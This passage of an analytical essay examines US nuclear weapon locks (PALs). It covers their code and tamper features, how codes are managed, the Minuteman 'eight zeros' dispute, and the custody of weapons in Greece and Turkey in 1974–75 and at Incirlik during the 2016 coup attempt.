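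These figures hold only if the codes are random and nobody has leaked one. A longer code adds no protection if everyone at the base knows it.

Another drawback of the limited-try feature is that anyone who reaches the keypad can put the weapon out of action by entering wrong codes, as can a frightened custodian who keeps misreading the right one. If the switch only locks, the owner loses some time, but a weapon that disables itself is lost for the rest of the war. That may be acceptable for a bomb in a vault that rebels are breaking into, but it is a serious weakness in a weapon the owner expects to need that day.

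### Working around the lock

Once codes were long enough and tries were limited, an intruder would try to bypass the lock rather than guess the code. The first PALs were vulnerable to this because engineers had attached them to the weapon's existing circuitry. Designers soon saw that someone who understood the weapon could work around the lock.

Designers first buried the switch deep inside the weapon, so that an intruder would have to take the weapon apart to reach it and then put it back together correctly. They also disguised some switches with false markings to mislead anyone who did not have the manual. Bellovin judges that bypassing the early PALs was difficult but possible. He quotes a weapons designer who said that bypassing a PAL should be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end".

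However, burying the lock only delays an attacker. It works well against a soldier with a toolbox and a few hours, but less well against engineers with a workshop and several weapons to practise on. False markings are weaker still against an ally, whose crews have trained alongside the Americans and may have seen the manuals.

In 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory worked on a weapon that would become unusable if anyone interfered with its lock, rather than trying to make the lock indestructible. By 1964, according to Stein and Feaver, they had shown that this could work, and categories D and F later incorporated it. Wiesner had thought this line of research necessary for his fourth objective, protection against an organized group or a foreign power.

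Tamper response limits repeated attempts to bypass the lock, much as the limited-try feature limits repeated guesses at the code. If the lock is only buried inside the weapon, an intruder can learn from a mistake and try again on the same weapon. With tamper response, one mistake may ruin the weapon. In some later designs, a protective skin encloses the PAL or the whole weapon, and breaking through it causes the damage automatically.

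Tamper response works automatically, but a custodian has to activate command disable. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, neither feature is on every weapon.

The automatic system cannot distinguish theft from a technician's mistake, while command disable leaves that judgement to a person. The handbook describes command disable as non-violent. The custodian should be more willing to use it because he does not have to set off an explosion near himself and allied soldiers. Kennedy's order to the Jupiter custodians in October 1962 would have been easier to carry out with command disable.

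A "permanently" disabled weapon can work again, but according to Stein and Feaver it first has to go back to the weapons plant for reassembly. The United States has such a plant and the host states in Europe do not, though a nuclear-armed invader might.

US weapons also contain safety devices that are easy to mistake for locks. They stop a fire, crash or lightning strike from setting off the weapon, and some respond only to a particular signal that an accident is unlikely to produce. As Bellovin points out, that signal is not classified, so it offers little protection against a determined enemy. Another device prevents arming until the weapon senses the motion of a real launch or release. The Department of Defense counts this device as both a safety and a control feature, since it hinders someone who has a warhead but no means of delivering it. It would hinder a host air force less, because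 the host already has the aircraft under nuclear sharing.

### Could a weapons laboratory defeat the lock?

Stein and Feaver reported that experts believed no one could detonate a weapon with a category D or F lock without the code, even with a set of drawings and the technical skill of an American national laboratory. If that is right, these locks would permanently prevent a hostile state from detonating a weapon it had seized, rather than just slow down rebels at an air base.

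Part of the claim is easy to accept because a well-designed lock does not depend on a secret design. The Bellovin slides draw a similar principle from the literature on weapon safety, that the vital secret should not be inside the device, so nobody can learn how to arm it by taking it apart. Drawings would then not help anyone find the code, but they might still greatly help someone bypass the lock. The claim therefore also requires the tamper response to work against people who know exactly where it is and what triggers it.

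Official documents are more cautious. A 1996 Department of Defense (DoD) manual says only that PALs provide delay. The department's 2013 directive, *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (last amended in 2022), refers to preventing unauthorized use, but it defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event and states that the word does not imply absolute assurance.

This wording does not refute the claim. It covers the whole arsenal, including weapons with weaker locks, while the 1987 claim applied only to the two best categories. Lawyers and engineers also rarely promise perfection in a directive. Still, the department has had decades to make a stronger promise about its newest locks and has not made one in these documents.

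A more telling rule in the same Department of Defense directive bars anyone with access to Sigma 14 information from the two-person teams that can get close to a weapon. Sigma 14 is the US government's category for secrets about how someone might deliberately cause an unauthorized detonation, and it explicitly includes "bypass scenarios". If detailed knowledge were useless without the code, there would be little reason to keep the people who have it away from the weapons. The rule may be simple caution, or it may mainly concern older designs, but it suggests that officials regard a well-informed insider as a real danger.

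Outsiders cannot settle whether PALs can be bypassed, because the designs are secret, and so are the results of any tests in which laboratory staff tried to defeat them. Strangers can attack a commercial lock or a published cipher for years and report what they find, so its survival is evidence of its strength. PALs have no such public record. Bellovin wrote that bypassing category F "does not appear to be possible", but he admitted in the same slides that he had no definite knowledge of how it works. His opinion rests largely on the same small literature, so it adds little independent support.

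Even if the claim is true, it covers only the detonation of a captured weapon as built, so it leaves open what a capable state might do with the nuclear material. It also describes someone with one weapon. A government that seized a base might have fifteen or twenty, and could ruin several to learn how the protection works.

The claim is best read as reporting the confidence of well-informed people in 1987, and as meaning that category D and F locks are very likely to stop a faction that holds a base for days. The locks would probably also hold for a long time against a host without a weapons laboratory. Whether they would stop a nuclear-armed state with years to work is unknown, so an owner state that had to plan for that case would be unwise to rely on them.

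### Who holds the codes

Keeping copies of the codes at many headquarters and bases gives an intruder more places to look and more people to threaten, but if only one or two headquarters have them, an enemy can disarm the force by destroying those buildings.

An order to use nuclear weapons involves two separate things: an authenticated message that the president or his appointee has approved their use, and the PAL code that unlocks the particular weapons. Bellovin explains that the card the president carries has codes for proving who he is, not for unlocking weapons. Someone who receives a valid order can't carry it out without the PAL code, and having the code doesn't give anyone the authority to use it.

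PAL codes are fairly widely distributed, though not to the people in charge of individual weapons. Bellovin reports that air bases hold the codes in encrypted form, and he suggests that the authorization message could carry the key that decrypts them. The base would then have its codes at hand but be unable to read them without the key, and headquarters would need to send only a short message. An intruder who searched the safe could not use the codes he found. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the system works this way.

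Encryption of this kind protects codes on their way to the weapon, but the PAL itself may not use the same mathematics. Sandia, another US weapons laboratory, built a prototype PAL in the 1980s that used public-key cryptography, but the government did not deploy it. The signed licences that engineers now propose for chips rely on the same family of methods. Codes of six or twelve digits are much too short for any known public-key system.

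The owner also has to change the codes from time to time. People who know them retire, change jobs or come under suspicion, and a code that a host officer glimpsed during an exercise might otherwise stay useful for years. Rekeying makes the old code useless, but the weapon, the base and the headquarters must then all have matching codes. If a technician changes the code in a bomb and the records aren't updated, the bomb won't unlock even when the order is genuine.

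Managing the codes requires a standing organization with its own staff, equipment and rules. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2015) refers its personnel to a technical manual, shared with the military, for handling codes and PAL-equipped weapons. In 1995 the government began developing a new system for managing PAL codes. The system combined nine software products and five pieces of hardware, became fully operational in November 2001, and was in place for all PAL systems by the spring of 2004. Intercontinental missile codes need similar work, and at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana a dedicated unit called the codes flight handles them, according to Park's *The Code to Nuclear Security*.

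A two-person rule supplements the codes. The Department of Defense requires at least two certified people whenever anyone has authorized access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognize a wrong action by the other. Splitting a combination between two people applies the same idea to the lock. Nuclear Weapon Archive describes PALs as needing two different codes, entered at the same time or nearly so, although the official definition mentions only "a prescribed, discrete code or combination". Either arrangement, like the two keys for the Jupiters, protects against one disloyal person but not against an armed group.

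All these precautions add steps between an order and its execution, and the military measures how often such steps go wrong. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) examines an instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for long-range nuclear forces. The command estimates the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every action needed to commit a weapon. Planners use that probability to estimate damage to the target, so garbled codes lower the expected damage much as faulty missiles do.

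Commanders can reduce the risk by releasing codes early. B-1 bombers on nuclear alert, for example, took off with the PALs in their weapons already unlocked. The crews still needed a separate code to use the weapons, but that barrier was in the aircraft rather than in the weapons. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that no command system can reconcile the flexibility that war requires with tight control, and that the danger of unauthorized launch grows after a first limited strike.

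### The eight zeros

The most famous story about nuclear codes involves a different kind of lock, used for Minuteman missiles. The missiles stood in silos in the United States, and their crews worked in underground control centres some distance away. Before a crew could launch the missiles, it had to "enable" them using a coded panel in the control centre. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares this step to cocking a pistol.

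*The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) stresses that a PAL is part of the weapon and sits behind its tamper-resistant barrier, while the Minuteman panel controlled the launch vehicle. If someone removed the warhead from the missile, the panel would no longer protect it. The panel was also meant to stop an unauthorized launch by American officers, not the use of captured weapons. People understandably confuse the two because the Department of Defense defines a PAL broadly enough to include devices that prevent "launching" as well as arming.

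Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later founded the nuclear abolition campaign Global Zero. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), he wrote that the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, had set the locks to eight zeros because it worried more about delays to a wartime launch than about an unauthorized one. Crews had to check, as part of their checklist, that no digit other than zero had been entered by accident. Blair wrote that Robert McNamara was furious when Blair told him that the locks had been in place but everyone knew the combination.

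A committee of Congress later asked the Air Force whether the launch code for Minuteman missiles had really been eight zeros. It was told that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied by quoting the 1973 version of a technical manual, which gave 00000000 as the normal setting of the panel's code switches, and a launch checklist with no step for entering anything else. The crew only had to turn a switch. In the March 1978 version, the crew had to insert an unlock code first. Blair also quoted SAC's own history for 1977, which described a plan to end the control centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from the centre.

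Both sides may be right about the zeros. According to the 1973 manual, as Blair himself quotes it, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel. The real code may therefore have been stored in the equipment, with the zeros only the resting position of the wheels. The history strongly supports Blair's larger point that before 1977 the crew could enable the missiles without a code from outside. However, his personal knowledge covers only the early 1970s, so the evidence for the earlier years, back to 1962, is thinner.

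None of this involved the bombs in Europe, and Kennedy's order had not covered missiles in American silos. But it shows how easily an organization that dislikes a lock can leave it in place and make it useless without a secretary of defense knowing. SAC changed the panels in 1977 largely to save money. It wanted fewer crews, which meant longer and more frequent duty, so it wanted to let one officer sleep during a shift. With only one person awake, the two-person rule no longer protected the missiles, so SAC moved the code out of the control centre to compensate.

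## Greece and Turkey, 1974–1975

In July 1974 Greece and Turkey came close to war over Cyprus while both had American nuclear weapons on their soil. A year later Turkey closed American installations in a dispute over military aid. Both times, officials in Washington had to decide what to do about weapons that the host country might seize. Kennedy had ordered locks for all of these weapons in 1962.

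The evidence is patchy. *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO's Southern Flank*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's official history, follows the diplomacy almost hour by hour, but censors blacked out many passages, apparently including those on nuclear weapons. The department's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), once top secret, gives dates and orders for the weapons, but censors removed most of the country names.

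### The coup in Cyprus and the Turkish invasion

About four-fifths of Cypriots were ethnic Greeks and most of the rest were Turks. A 1960 treaty gave Britain, Greece and Turkey the right to intervene if the island's constitution or sovereignty came under threat. Greece had been under military rule since 1967, and its leader in 1974, Brigadier General Dimitrios Ioannidis, wanted to unite Cyprus with Greece. On 15 July he ordered the Greek officers who led the Cypriot National Guard to overthrow the island's president, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey landed troops on 20 July.

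Either country might now attack the other. CIA director William Colby had warned that Turkey might also strike Greek airfields. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger thought that Greece might attack in Thrace, on the mainland, and called the Greek government "unsophisticated, irresponsible" and increasingly desperate.

That government was also collapsing. It ordered a mobilization on 20 July, which went badly and put officers who were not loyal to it in command of combat units. Two days later, officers of one army corps demanded a new council of civilian and military leaders, and early on 24 July a civilian, Constantine Karamanlis, became prime minister. An American guarding warheads in Greece that week might have faced troops loyal to the junta, troops trying to replace it, or a Turkish air raid.

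The junta did seize some American military supplies. On 20 July a Pentagon official told the White House crisis group that the Greeks had commandeered an American merchant ship towing ten barges of munitions, three of them meant for Turkey, and unloaded the cargo in Greece. Nothing suggests that the barges carried nuclear weapons, but the seizure showed that the host government was willing to take its ally's property when desperate.

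A ceasefire on 22 July lasted until mid-August, when Turkey attacked again and took about 40 percent of the island. Karamanlis then pulled Greek forces out of NATO's command structure, though Greece kept its seat in the Nuclear Planning Group, where the allies discuss nuclear policy. Any American nuclear weapons still in Greece were therefore in a country whose forces were no longer under NATO command.

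### What Washington did with the weapons in July 1974

When the Turkish troops landed, Schlesinger sent an order to the US European Command. The published text mentions "aircraft in Greece and Turkey and from surface-to-air missiles in Greece", but censors removed the words just before that phrase, which would show what the command had to do.

The order most likely told crews to take nuclear weapons off the alert aircraft and the air-defence missiles. The surviving word "from" suggests this, as does a September 1975 Pentagon memorandum summarised in the Department of Defense's custody history. The memorandum, which concerned weapons in NATO Europe outside the central region, noted that crews had replaced the nuclear warheads on air-defence missiles with conventional ones. The country and the occasion are missing, so the unloading is a good inference rather than a documented fact.

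Unloading the weapons would have made sense against either danger. A pilot cannot take off with a bomb that is in a bunker, and an air raid on the runway is less likely to hit it. But the weapon stays in the host country. According to the memorandum, the warheads taken off the missiles were still in storage, and so still needed American custodians and guards.

Schlesinger seems to have acted out of caution rather than on a specific warning. The Department of Defense's historians write that he did not want to take chances, "although" intelligence agencies had earlier reached a conclusion about what would happen in a war. Censors removed that conclusion too, but the word "although" implies that it was reassuring.

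Henry Kissinger, then both Secretary of State and national security adviser, told the British foreign secretary by telephone that the nuclear weapons in Greece and Turkey "had been secured", according to a British file cited by the National Security Archive. This confirms that Washington took some action in both countries, but not what it did, since "secured" could mean more guards, unloaded aircraft or a move to another site.

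On 21 July Schlesinger and Kissinger argued over a proposal whose description takes up most of a page, nearly all of it blacked out. According to the readable end of the passage, the Soviets would have to be told but would not object, since they would see it as "quite a plum". Schlesinger won Kissinger over, at least for a while. That afternoon Washington gave Greece and Turkey twelve hours to accept a ceasefire and warned them of a consequence that censors have also removed, and both governments gave in.

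A threat to withdraw nuclear weapons would fit these fragments well, because Moscow would have welcomed a withdrawal and both allies would have disliked it. If that was the threat, Washington used removal to pressure its allies as well as to protect the weapons. But a threat to cut off military aid could also fit the ultimatum.

The custody history also records that all weapons left one location on 18 July 1974, three days after the coup in Cyprus. The place name is missing, and officials had been considering a withdrawal from an Asian host country since 1972, so the removal may be unrelated to the Cyprus crisis.

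### The embargo and the closed bases

US law allowed countries to use American-supplied weapons only in self-defence, and many members of Congress thought Turkey had broken this rule in Cyprus. Over President Ford's objections, Congress stopped military sales and aid to Turkey from 5 February 1975. The ban held back 24 fighter aircraft on which Turkey was already paying instalments, interest and storage fees.

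On 24 July the House of Representatives rejected a bill to ease the ban, by 223 votes to 206. Turkey at once declared its 1969 defence agreement with the United States void and suspended American operations at four major intelligence sites and a radio navigation station. Incirlik, the air base where the United States stored nuclear weapons, stayed open because Turkey regarded it as a NATO facility, but the Americans could use it only for NATO work.

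Turkey closed American intelligence sites without having to fight, and the United States lost more than 80 percent of the information it had been collecting from sites there, including some unique data on Soviet missile tests.

Ford discussed the nuclear weapons with Schlesinger and General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on 9 August. Some event had raised doubts about their security, but what happened is still secret, according to the National Security Archive. Brown said that "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably the storage sites, during the takeover of American facilities. If the American officer in charge could not reach anyone outside, he had discretion to start shooting. Brown wanted to limit those instructions to "an obvious raid".

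Brown's worry is understandable, because two Turkish soldiers in the wrong place might be lost or might be starting an attack. An officer who fired too soon could turn a quarrel over aid into a battle between allies, but one who waited too long might lose control of the site. A good lock makes waiting safer, but it is unclear which locks the bombs at Incirlik had in 1975. The Archive's account of the meeting covers guards, diplomacy and removal but does not mention locks.

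To avoid a "nasty incident", Schlesinger planned to tell the Turkish government that there had been some "mistake" and then "get [the bombs] out". Turkey would have had to cooperate, or at least not notice, because the bombs would have had to leave through a base where it had just restricted American activity. A local commander could not have decided to move them, because on 30 April Ford had ordered that no nuclear weapons leave overseas areas without his express approval.

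Timing a removal is also difficult. In 1972 State and Defense Department officials had studied a withdrawal from the unnamed Asian host. They concluded that a sudden removal would badly shake the ally, while advance notice could make it more likely to try to stop the weapons from leaving. They also reported that the host received no notice of ordinary weapon movements, and that they did not know how much the host knew about the number of weapons on its soil. An owner that wants to keep the option of removal therefore has reason to move weapons quietly and often, so that a final withdrawal looks like a routine shipment.

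Turkey made no move against the weapons, and Brown told Ford that the Turks had so far acted "very responsibly". Some of the weapons may have been withdrawn anyway. The Department of Defense's custody history mentions bombs for US forces in one country. Some left in 1975, and the rest were due to leave by late 1977. In March 1977 the State Department asked to delay removing the rest until Congress had considered a defence cooperation agreement with the host country. Turkey had signed such an agreement a year earlier, and Congress had not yet acted on it, so the country may well be Turkey. If so, removing the bombs became harder after the crisis, because it might upset the negotiations over the bases.

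Congress eased the embargo in October 1975 and lifted the rest in 1978, when Turkey restored American access to its facilities. Schlesinger complained that the Turks had learned, "erroneously or not, their blackmail power" over American facilities.

### How many weapons had locks

The claim that many weapons had no PAL in 1974 comes from Thomas Reed, a former weapons designer who worked in the Pentagon in the mid-1970s and became Secretary of the Air Force in 1976. His memoir, *At the Abyss* (2004), describes an armed quarrel between two NATO members in 1974. During the quarrel, he wrote, the Secretary of Defense learned that many tactical nuclear weapons had no PALs and that some of the two countries' military commanders wanted the weapons. Installing the remaining locks took two more years.

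Reed did not name the countries, but Greece and Turkey are the only plausible pair. He published the story thirty years later, and his account of the missing locks is easier to believe than his claim that commanders wanted the weapons. The missing locks fit the orders that presidents kept giving. The readable parts of the official histories do not mention commanders who wanted the weapons, though the censored passages may. "Wanted" is also vague, and could mean that officers planned to seize the weapons, requested their release or only talked loosely about them.

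| Date | What the president ordered | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 1962 | Kennedy: locks for all weapons in NATO commands | None in the order; planners estimated August 1964 |
| July 1973 | Nixon: continue installing PALs in weapons deployed to NATO Europe; replace tactical bombs at a censored location with PAL-equipped ones | End of 1974 for the replacement bombs |
| October 1974 | Ford: replace weapons without PALs at a censored location | End of fiscal year 1976 (30 June 1976) |
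| July 1976 | Ford: all weapons deployed to NATO Europe to have PALs | None given |

Installation was therefore still going on in 1973, nine years after the planners had expected to finish. If the 1973 and 1974 orders cover the same bombs, the deadline slipped by eighteen months. The new deadline of June 1976 fits Reed's "two more years". A week after that deadline, Ford again required PALs on every weapon in NATO Europe. He may have been repeating a standing rule, or the work may have been unfinished.

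In at least one place, the United States dealt with the problem by removing every weapon that lacked a PAL. According to the custody history, this happened in December 1974 at a location whose name is censored, and only some tactical bombs remained.

Stein and Feaver found that mechanical locks still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1981, which seems to conflict with Reed's completion date of 1976. Both can be right if a mechanical combination lock counts as a PAL. Every weapon could then have had some lock by 1976, even if about half still had the oldest and weakest kind in 1981. But the 1972 paper on the Asian host described PALs as "electromechanical locking devices", and on that narrower definition the work was only about half done in 1981.

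The difference would have mattered in a seizure. At ten seconds each, someone could try all 1,000 combinations of the earliest three-digit locks in less than three hours. Such a lock might have stopped one pilot or a disturbed sentry, but it would hardly have slowed a Greek or Turkish unit that held a storage site overnight.

Military resistance explains some of the delay, but in some places the locks also could not be introduced until PAL-equipped replacement weapons were available. Nixon's 1973 order called for PALs in weapons across NATO Europe, but at one censored location it called for replacing the tactical bombs with PAL-equipped ones. Ford's 1974 order also called for replacements at a censored location. In 1977 officials had to revise their deployment plans for Europe, partly because past funding problems had delayed deliveries of the B61, a bomb whose later versions had the much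 stronger category D lock.

Later officials could therefore learn little from Kennedy's order about how any particular weapon was protected. By Reed's account, Schlesinger discovered the gap only when two hosts were already fighting, too late to install anything. He could still unload aircraft, rely on guards, negotiate with the hosts or plan a withdrawal, and the record suggests he used all of these options, but each depended to some degree on the host's restraint. An owner state needs a current list of which weapon has which lock, checked by someone outside the units that hold the weapons, to know before a crisis whether it can rely on its locks.

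## Incirlik during the 2016 coup attempt

On the night of Friday, 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. The attempt soon failed, but it involved Incirlik, the base in southern Turkey that reportedly held more American nuclear weapons than any other in Europe. The base's Turkish commander was among the suspected plotters. Turkey had left Incirlik open for NATO work in 1975 while it closed other American installations, but in 2016 the government cut off the base's electricity and closed its airspace. That week, the Americans there faced possible threats from both rebels who worked on the base and a host government that was angry with Washington.

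### From 15 to 22 July

On the Friday night of the coup attempt, American aircraft from Incirlik were flying missions against Islamic State in Syria and Iraq. *Interviews Reveal Chaos at Incirlik on Night of Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Sisk, 2016) draws on accounts that Americans at the base gave to two newspapers. A Turkish tanker had just taken off from Incirlik to refuel F-16s that would bomb the Turkish parliament. Colonel David Trucksa, who commanded an American air group there, learned of the coup when a subordinate told him to switch on the television. The power went out while he was wondering what to do if somebody attacked the base. The control tower, which had to guide his aircraft home, stopped working until the base switched to generators. By daybreak the base was on full alert.

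It is uncertain how much the plotters used Incirlik. WGBH (2016), a public broadcaster in Boston, reported little evidence against the personnel stationed there, although Turkish officials said those personnel had refuelled the plotters' jets in the air. A journalist WGBH interviewed had also heard allegations that some of the plotters' F-16s took off from the base. The refuelling claim is better supported because later accounts accept it, but those accounts may all rest on what the Turkish government said.

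On Saturday Turkey sealed off the base for several hours and closed the airspace, which grounded all flights and stopped the American strikes. Flights resumed on Sunday. The Pentagon's press secretary, Peter Cook, said that day that American facilities were still running on internal power and that base operations "have not been affected", which is hard to reconcile with Saturday's halt in strikes.

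As the coup failed, General Bekir Ercan Van, the Turkish commander of the base, asked the Americans for asylum. They refused, and reportedly told him that Incirlik was Turkish soil and they could do nothing for him. The American nuclear bombs stored at the base were on Turkish soil too. Turkish police arrested Van, and by Sunday the press was reporting that eleven other service members from the base had also been arrested.

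The base ran on generators until mains power returned on 22 July. According to the Los Angeles Times' *How a stockpile of America's nuclear weapons got tangled up*, security was at its highest level throughout, and the 3,000 American service personnel had orders to stay on the base. Turkish police occasionally drove onto the base to arrest someone. Derrick Goode, an American sergeant, said they never questioned US personnel or searched US facilities.

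Goode, who was at the base, also said nothing ran short or had to be rationed. Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Karns, an Air Force spokesman in Qatar, said the power cut had forced the base to ration water and slightly reduce its bombing missions. Karns was not there, but a military spokesman has little reason to invent a shortage. Either way, the generators kept the base working for a week.

In late July, Turkish citizens protested outside the base and called for its closure. Turkey's labour minister had accused the United States of complicity in the coup attempt, and Erdogan was demanding the extradition of Fethullah Gulen, a cleric living in Pennsylvania whom he blamed for the attempt. Even so, Turkish officials promised that the Americans would keep their access to the base. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, received the same assurance when he visited soon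 afterwards.

### What protected the bombs

The bombs were in a fenced zone called the NATO area, and another fence surrounded the whole base. Cheryl Rofer, who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory for 35 years, thought Turkish personnel probably guarded the outer fence. She explained in *Are Nuclear Weapons Stored in Turkey Under Threat?* (2016) that she had no special knowledge of Incirlik and was reasoning from how the United States protects its weapons elsewhere. If she was right, the guards at the outer fence answered to a commander whom the government was about to arrest.

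A nearly new double fence surrounded the NATO area. *Upgrades At US Nuclear Bases In Europe Acknowledge Security Risk* (Kristensen, 2015) used commercial satellite images to describe the fence during construction. It was 4,200 metres long, with lighting, cameras and intrusion sensors, and a road for patrol vehicles ran between its two lines. It had five or six entrances, three of them for aircraft. The fence enclosed 21 aircraft shelters with underground vaults, but four more vaults that the Air Force had installed in 1998 were outside it.

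A Turkish company, Kuanta Construction, built this fence under a contract with the Turkish defence ministry. Host-country firms might also work on later security features around the bombs, according to The War Zone's *USAF is spending millions to upgrade Turkey bases*. This arrangement made sense for a shared base, but it probably meant that the Turkish government knew the layout of the fence and its gates in detail. Such a fence protects much better against terrorists from across the Syrian border, 110 kilometres away, than against the Turkish state.

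Kristensen estimated that about 130 American guards defended the weapons full-time. If they worked three equal shifts, about 43 would be on duty at any time, or roughly one for every 100 metres of fence. In an emergency the whole unit would turn out, with help from other Americans on the base. Rofer expected their orders to include shooting to kill. That is a strong defence against a small group of thieves, but the Turkish armed forces were the second largest in NATO.

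Each of the 21 vaults could hold four bombs, and the estimated 50 bombs would have put two or three in each. The bombs hung on racks that had to rise out of the floor, and Rofer thought the controls probably needed keys or codes. An intruder would have had to open only one vault to take a single bomb, but taking them all would have meant repeating the work in shelter after shelter.

The bombs' size and weight gave less protection. Rofer guessed that two or three people could handle one, or fewer with a dolly. An air base has equipment for moving heavy bombs, so the weight would have slowed outsiders much more than the base's own staff.

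Experts disagreed most about the PALs. Wesley Clark, a former NATO supreme commander, said that a captured bomb would be "like having a block of concrete". Robert Peurifoy, a retired engineer from the Sandia weapons laboratory who had designed the first controls on the use of nuclear weapons in Europe, thought the locks might only delay a terrorist. "Either you keep custody or you should expect a mushroom cloud," he told the Los Angeles Times, though he added that it might not happen overnight. Rofer thought someone might defeat the lock within weeks or months, but not while American forces were hunting for the bomb.

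Peurifoy had inside knowledge of the early devices, but the bombs of 2016 had newer ones. *Arsenal and Missile Types*, from the non-governmental nuclear security group NTI, lists the weapons in Turkey as B61-3s and B61-4s. These were later versions of the bomb, so they probably had category D or F locks. Clark's comparison fits those locks better, at least for a faction with only a few days to work on them. Peurifoy's warning is more relevant to a state that holds the bomb and has years to work on it.

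### Official facts and estimates

Much of this description rests on the work of one researcher. The US government had never acknowledged having nuclear weapons at Incirlik, and defence officials refused to answer questions about them after the coup attempt. Proto Thema's *Concerns raised over military presence, nukes stored in Turkey* (2017) reports that General John Hyten, who commanded US long-range nuclear forces, still would not discuss where the weapons were or the security at Incirlik a year later.

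However, official documents come close to confirming that Turkey hosted the weapons. The Department of Defense's March 2014 budget request listed Turkey among the countries where NATO had paid for secure nuclear weapons storage. A leaked American diplomatic cable, quoted in *NATO Nukes* (Lewis, 2010), is more explicit. It records a November 2009 conversation in which a senior State Department official worried that withdrawing nuclear weapons from Germany would make it politically hard for Turkey to keep "its own stockpile".

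| Claim about Incirlik in July 2016 | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Turkey had storage sites for nuclear weapons | Official: US budget request of 2014 |
| Bombs were present at the base | No official confirmation; strong indirect evidence |
| There were about 50 of them | Kristensen's estimate |
| 21 vaults lay inside the double fence | Kristensen's count, using satellite images |
| About 130 guards protected them | Kristensen's estimate, in the Los Angeles Times |
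| The bombs had PALs | Unofficial reports, consistent with President Ford's order of 1976 |
| The base ran on generators for about a week | Official: US military statements |
| A tanker from the base refuelled the plotters' jets | Turkish officials |

Many sources give the figure of 50, but this adds little support for it. For example, Proto Thema's *US has 150 nuclear weapons in five NATO countries* (2017) covers a Turkish parliamentary report on the weapons but takes its number for Turkey from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), where Kristensen works.

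### The dispute over withdrawal

Within days of the coup attempt, Kristensen told the Los Angeles Times that the United States should pull the weapons out. He argued that Europe had for two decades held more bombs than it needed, that Incirlik was the American nuclear base closest to a war zone, and that Turkey now had "a deeply fractured political and military system". Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon official and White House adviser, agreed that the country had been much more stable two years earlier.

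The bombs' low military value strengthened this case. Turkey did not let the United States keep a fighter wing at Incirlik, so American aircraft would have had to fly in to collect the bombs. Aaron Stein, a Turkey analyst at the Atlantic Council, said Russia would see the aircraft coming and might strike the base first. He called the bombs "entirely symbolic" but saw no easy way to remove them. Joseph Cirincione, a critic of the deployment, said they stayed because of bureaucratic inertia and vague concerns about defending allies.

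Critics also doubted the physical security. In 2008 an Air Force review found that most nuclear storage sites in Europe fell short of American standards. In 2010 peace activists climbed the fence at Kleine Brogel in Belgium and wandered for an hour near buildings with nuclear vaults, according to *Nukes in Turkey Raise Concerns About Weapons Throughout Europe*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO. Rofer acknowledged such intrusions but replied that the demonstrators had never come close to the weapons. The 2008 finding was also out of date for Incirlik, which had since got its double fence. Kristensen took the fence as proof that official assurances had been wrong for years, but it was also a reason to worry less in 2016 than before.

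Amy Woolf of the Congressional Research Service gave the fullest version of the opposing case. She conceded that the base was "not impenetrable" and that a determined group with inside help might reach the vaults and eventually disable the PALs. But she judged the probability of success extremely low, because the group would have to do this while US and NATO forces used every means, including deadly force, to recover the weapon. Rofer similarly judged the danger from the coup to be "not much". Eric Edelman, a former ambassador to Turkey, said he had no concern about the weapons' security, even though the purges had left junior officers in charge of the Turkish forces.

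Other objections to withdrawal were political. Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, warned that if Washington removed the bombs because Turkey was too unstable to host them, people would ask whether Turkey was reliable enough to be an ally. Newer NATO members in eastern Europe, close to Russia, might see any withdrawal as a weakening of the American commitment. The United States could move the bombs to another country with suitable vaults, but that country's government would have to agree.

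The reassurances about security applied mainly to theft. Rofer wrote that people that week feared both that plotters or terrorists would steal a bomb in the confusion and that forces loyal to the government would overrun the storage area. She set out to address only the first fear, because secrecy and the limits of her knowledge kept her from fully addressing the second. Woolf's estimate also assumes that American and allied forces could reach the weapon. The Turkish army would probably have helped them recover a bomb from thieves in the Turkish countryside, but they would have had to fight that army if the Turkish government had seized the bomb.

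Roth's *Nuclear Security in Turkey* presents Woolf's assessment alongside that of Mark Fitzpatrick of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Fitzpatrick saw more reason to worry than during Turkey's earlier coups, because the base's commander had used it for the plot, the government had cut its power, and a minister was blaming the United States. In a report covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, called keeping the bombs at Incirlik "a roll of the dice". The center thought nobody could know whether the United States would have kept control of them in a longer conflict, and it wanted all B61s removed from Europe.

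Woolf and Rofer have the better argument about theft during the coup, since thieves would have had to get past several barriers quickly while the guards were already on full alert. The critics' case is stronger on seizure by the host government, and official silence makes it hard to answer. But their evidence concerns what Turkey could do, and nothing public suggests that its government wanted the bombs.

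### Power, airspace and access

No public account describes the plotters or the government trying to reach the bombs. Apparently nobody tried a code, opened a vault or fought the guards, so the week provided no evidence about how well the PALs work. The locks may have deterred an attempt, but there is no sign that anyone considered one.

The congressional visitors of 1960 had feared that rebel officers in Turkey might seize a nuclear weapon and threaten their rivals with it. In 2016 a suspected plotter commanded the base where the weapons were kept. He reportedly used it to refuel the plotters' jets, but when the coup began to fail he asked the Americans for protection instead of trying to seize the bombs. A coup can succeed or fail in a single night, so rebels have little use for a bomb they can't arm by morning. A lock that lasts only a few days may therefore remove most of the temptation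 to seize one.

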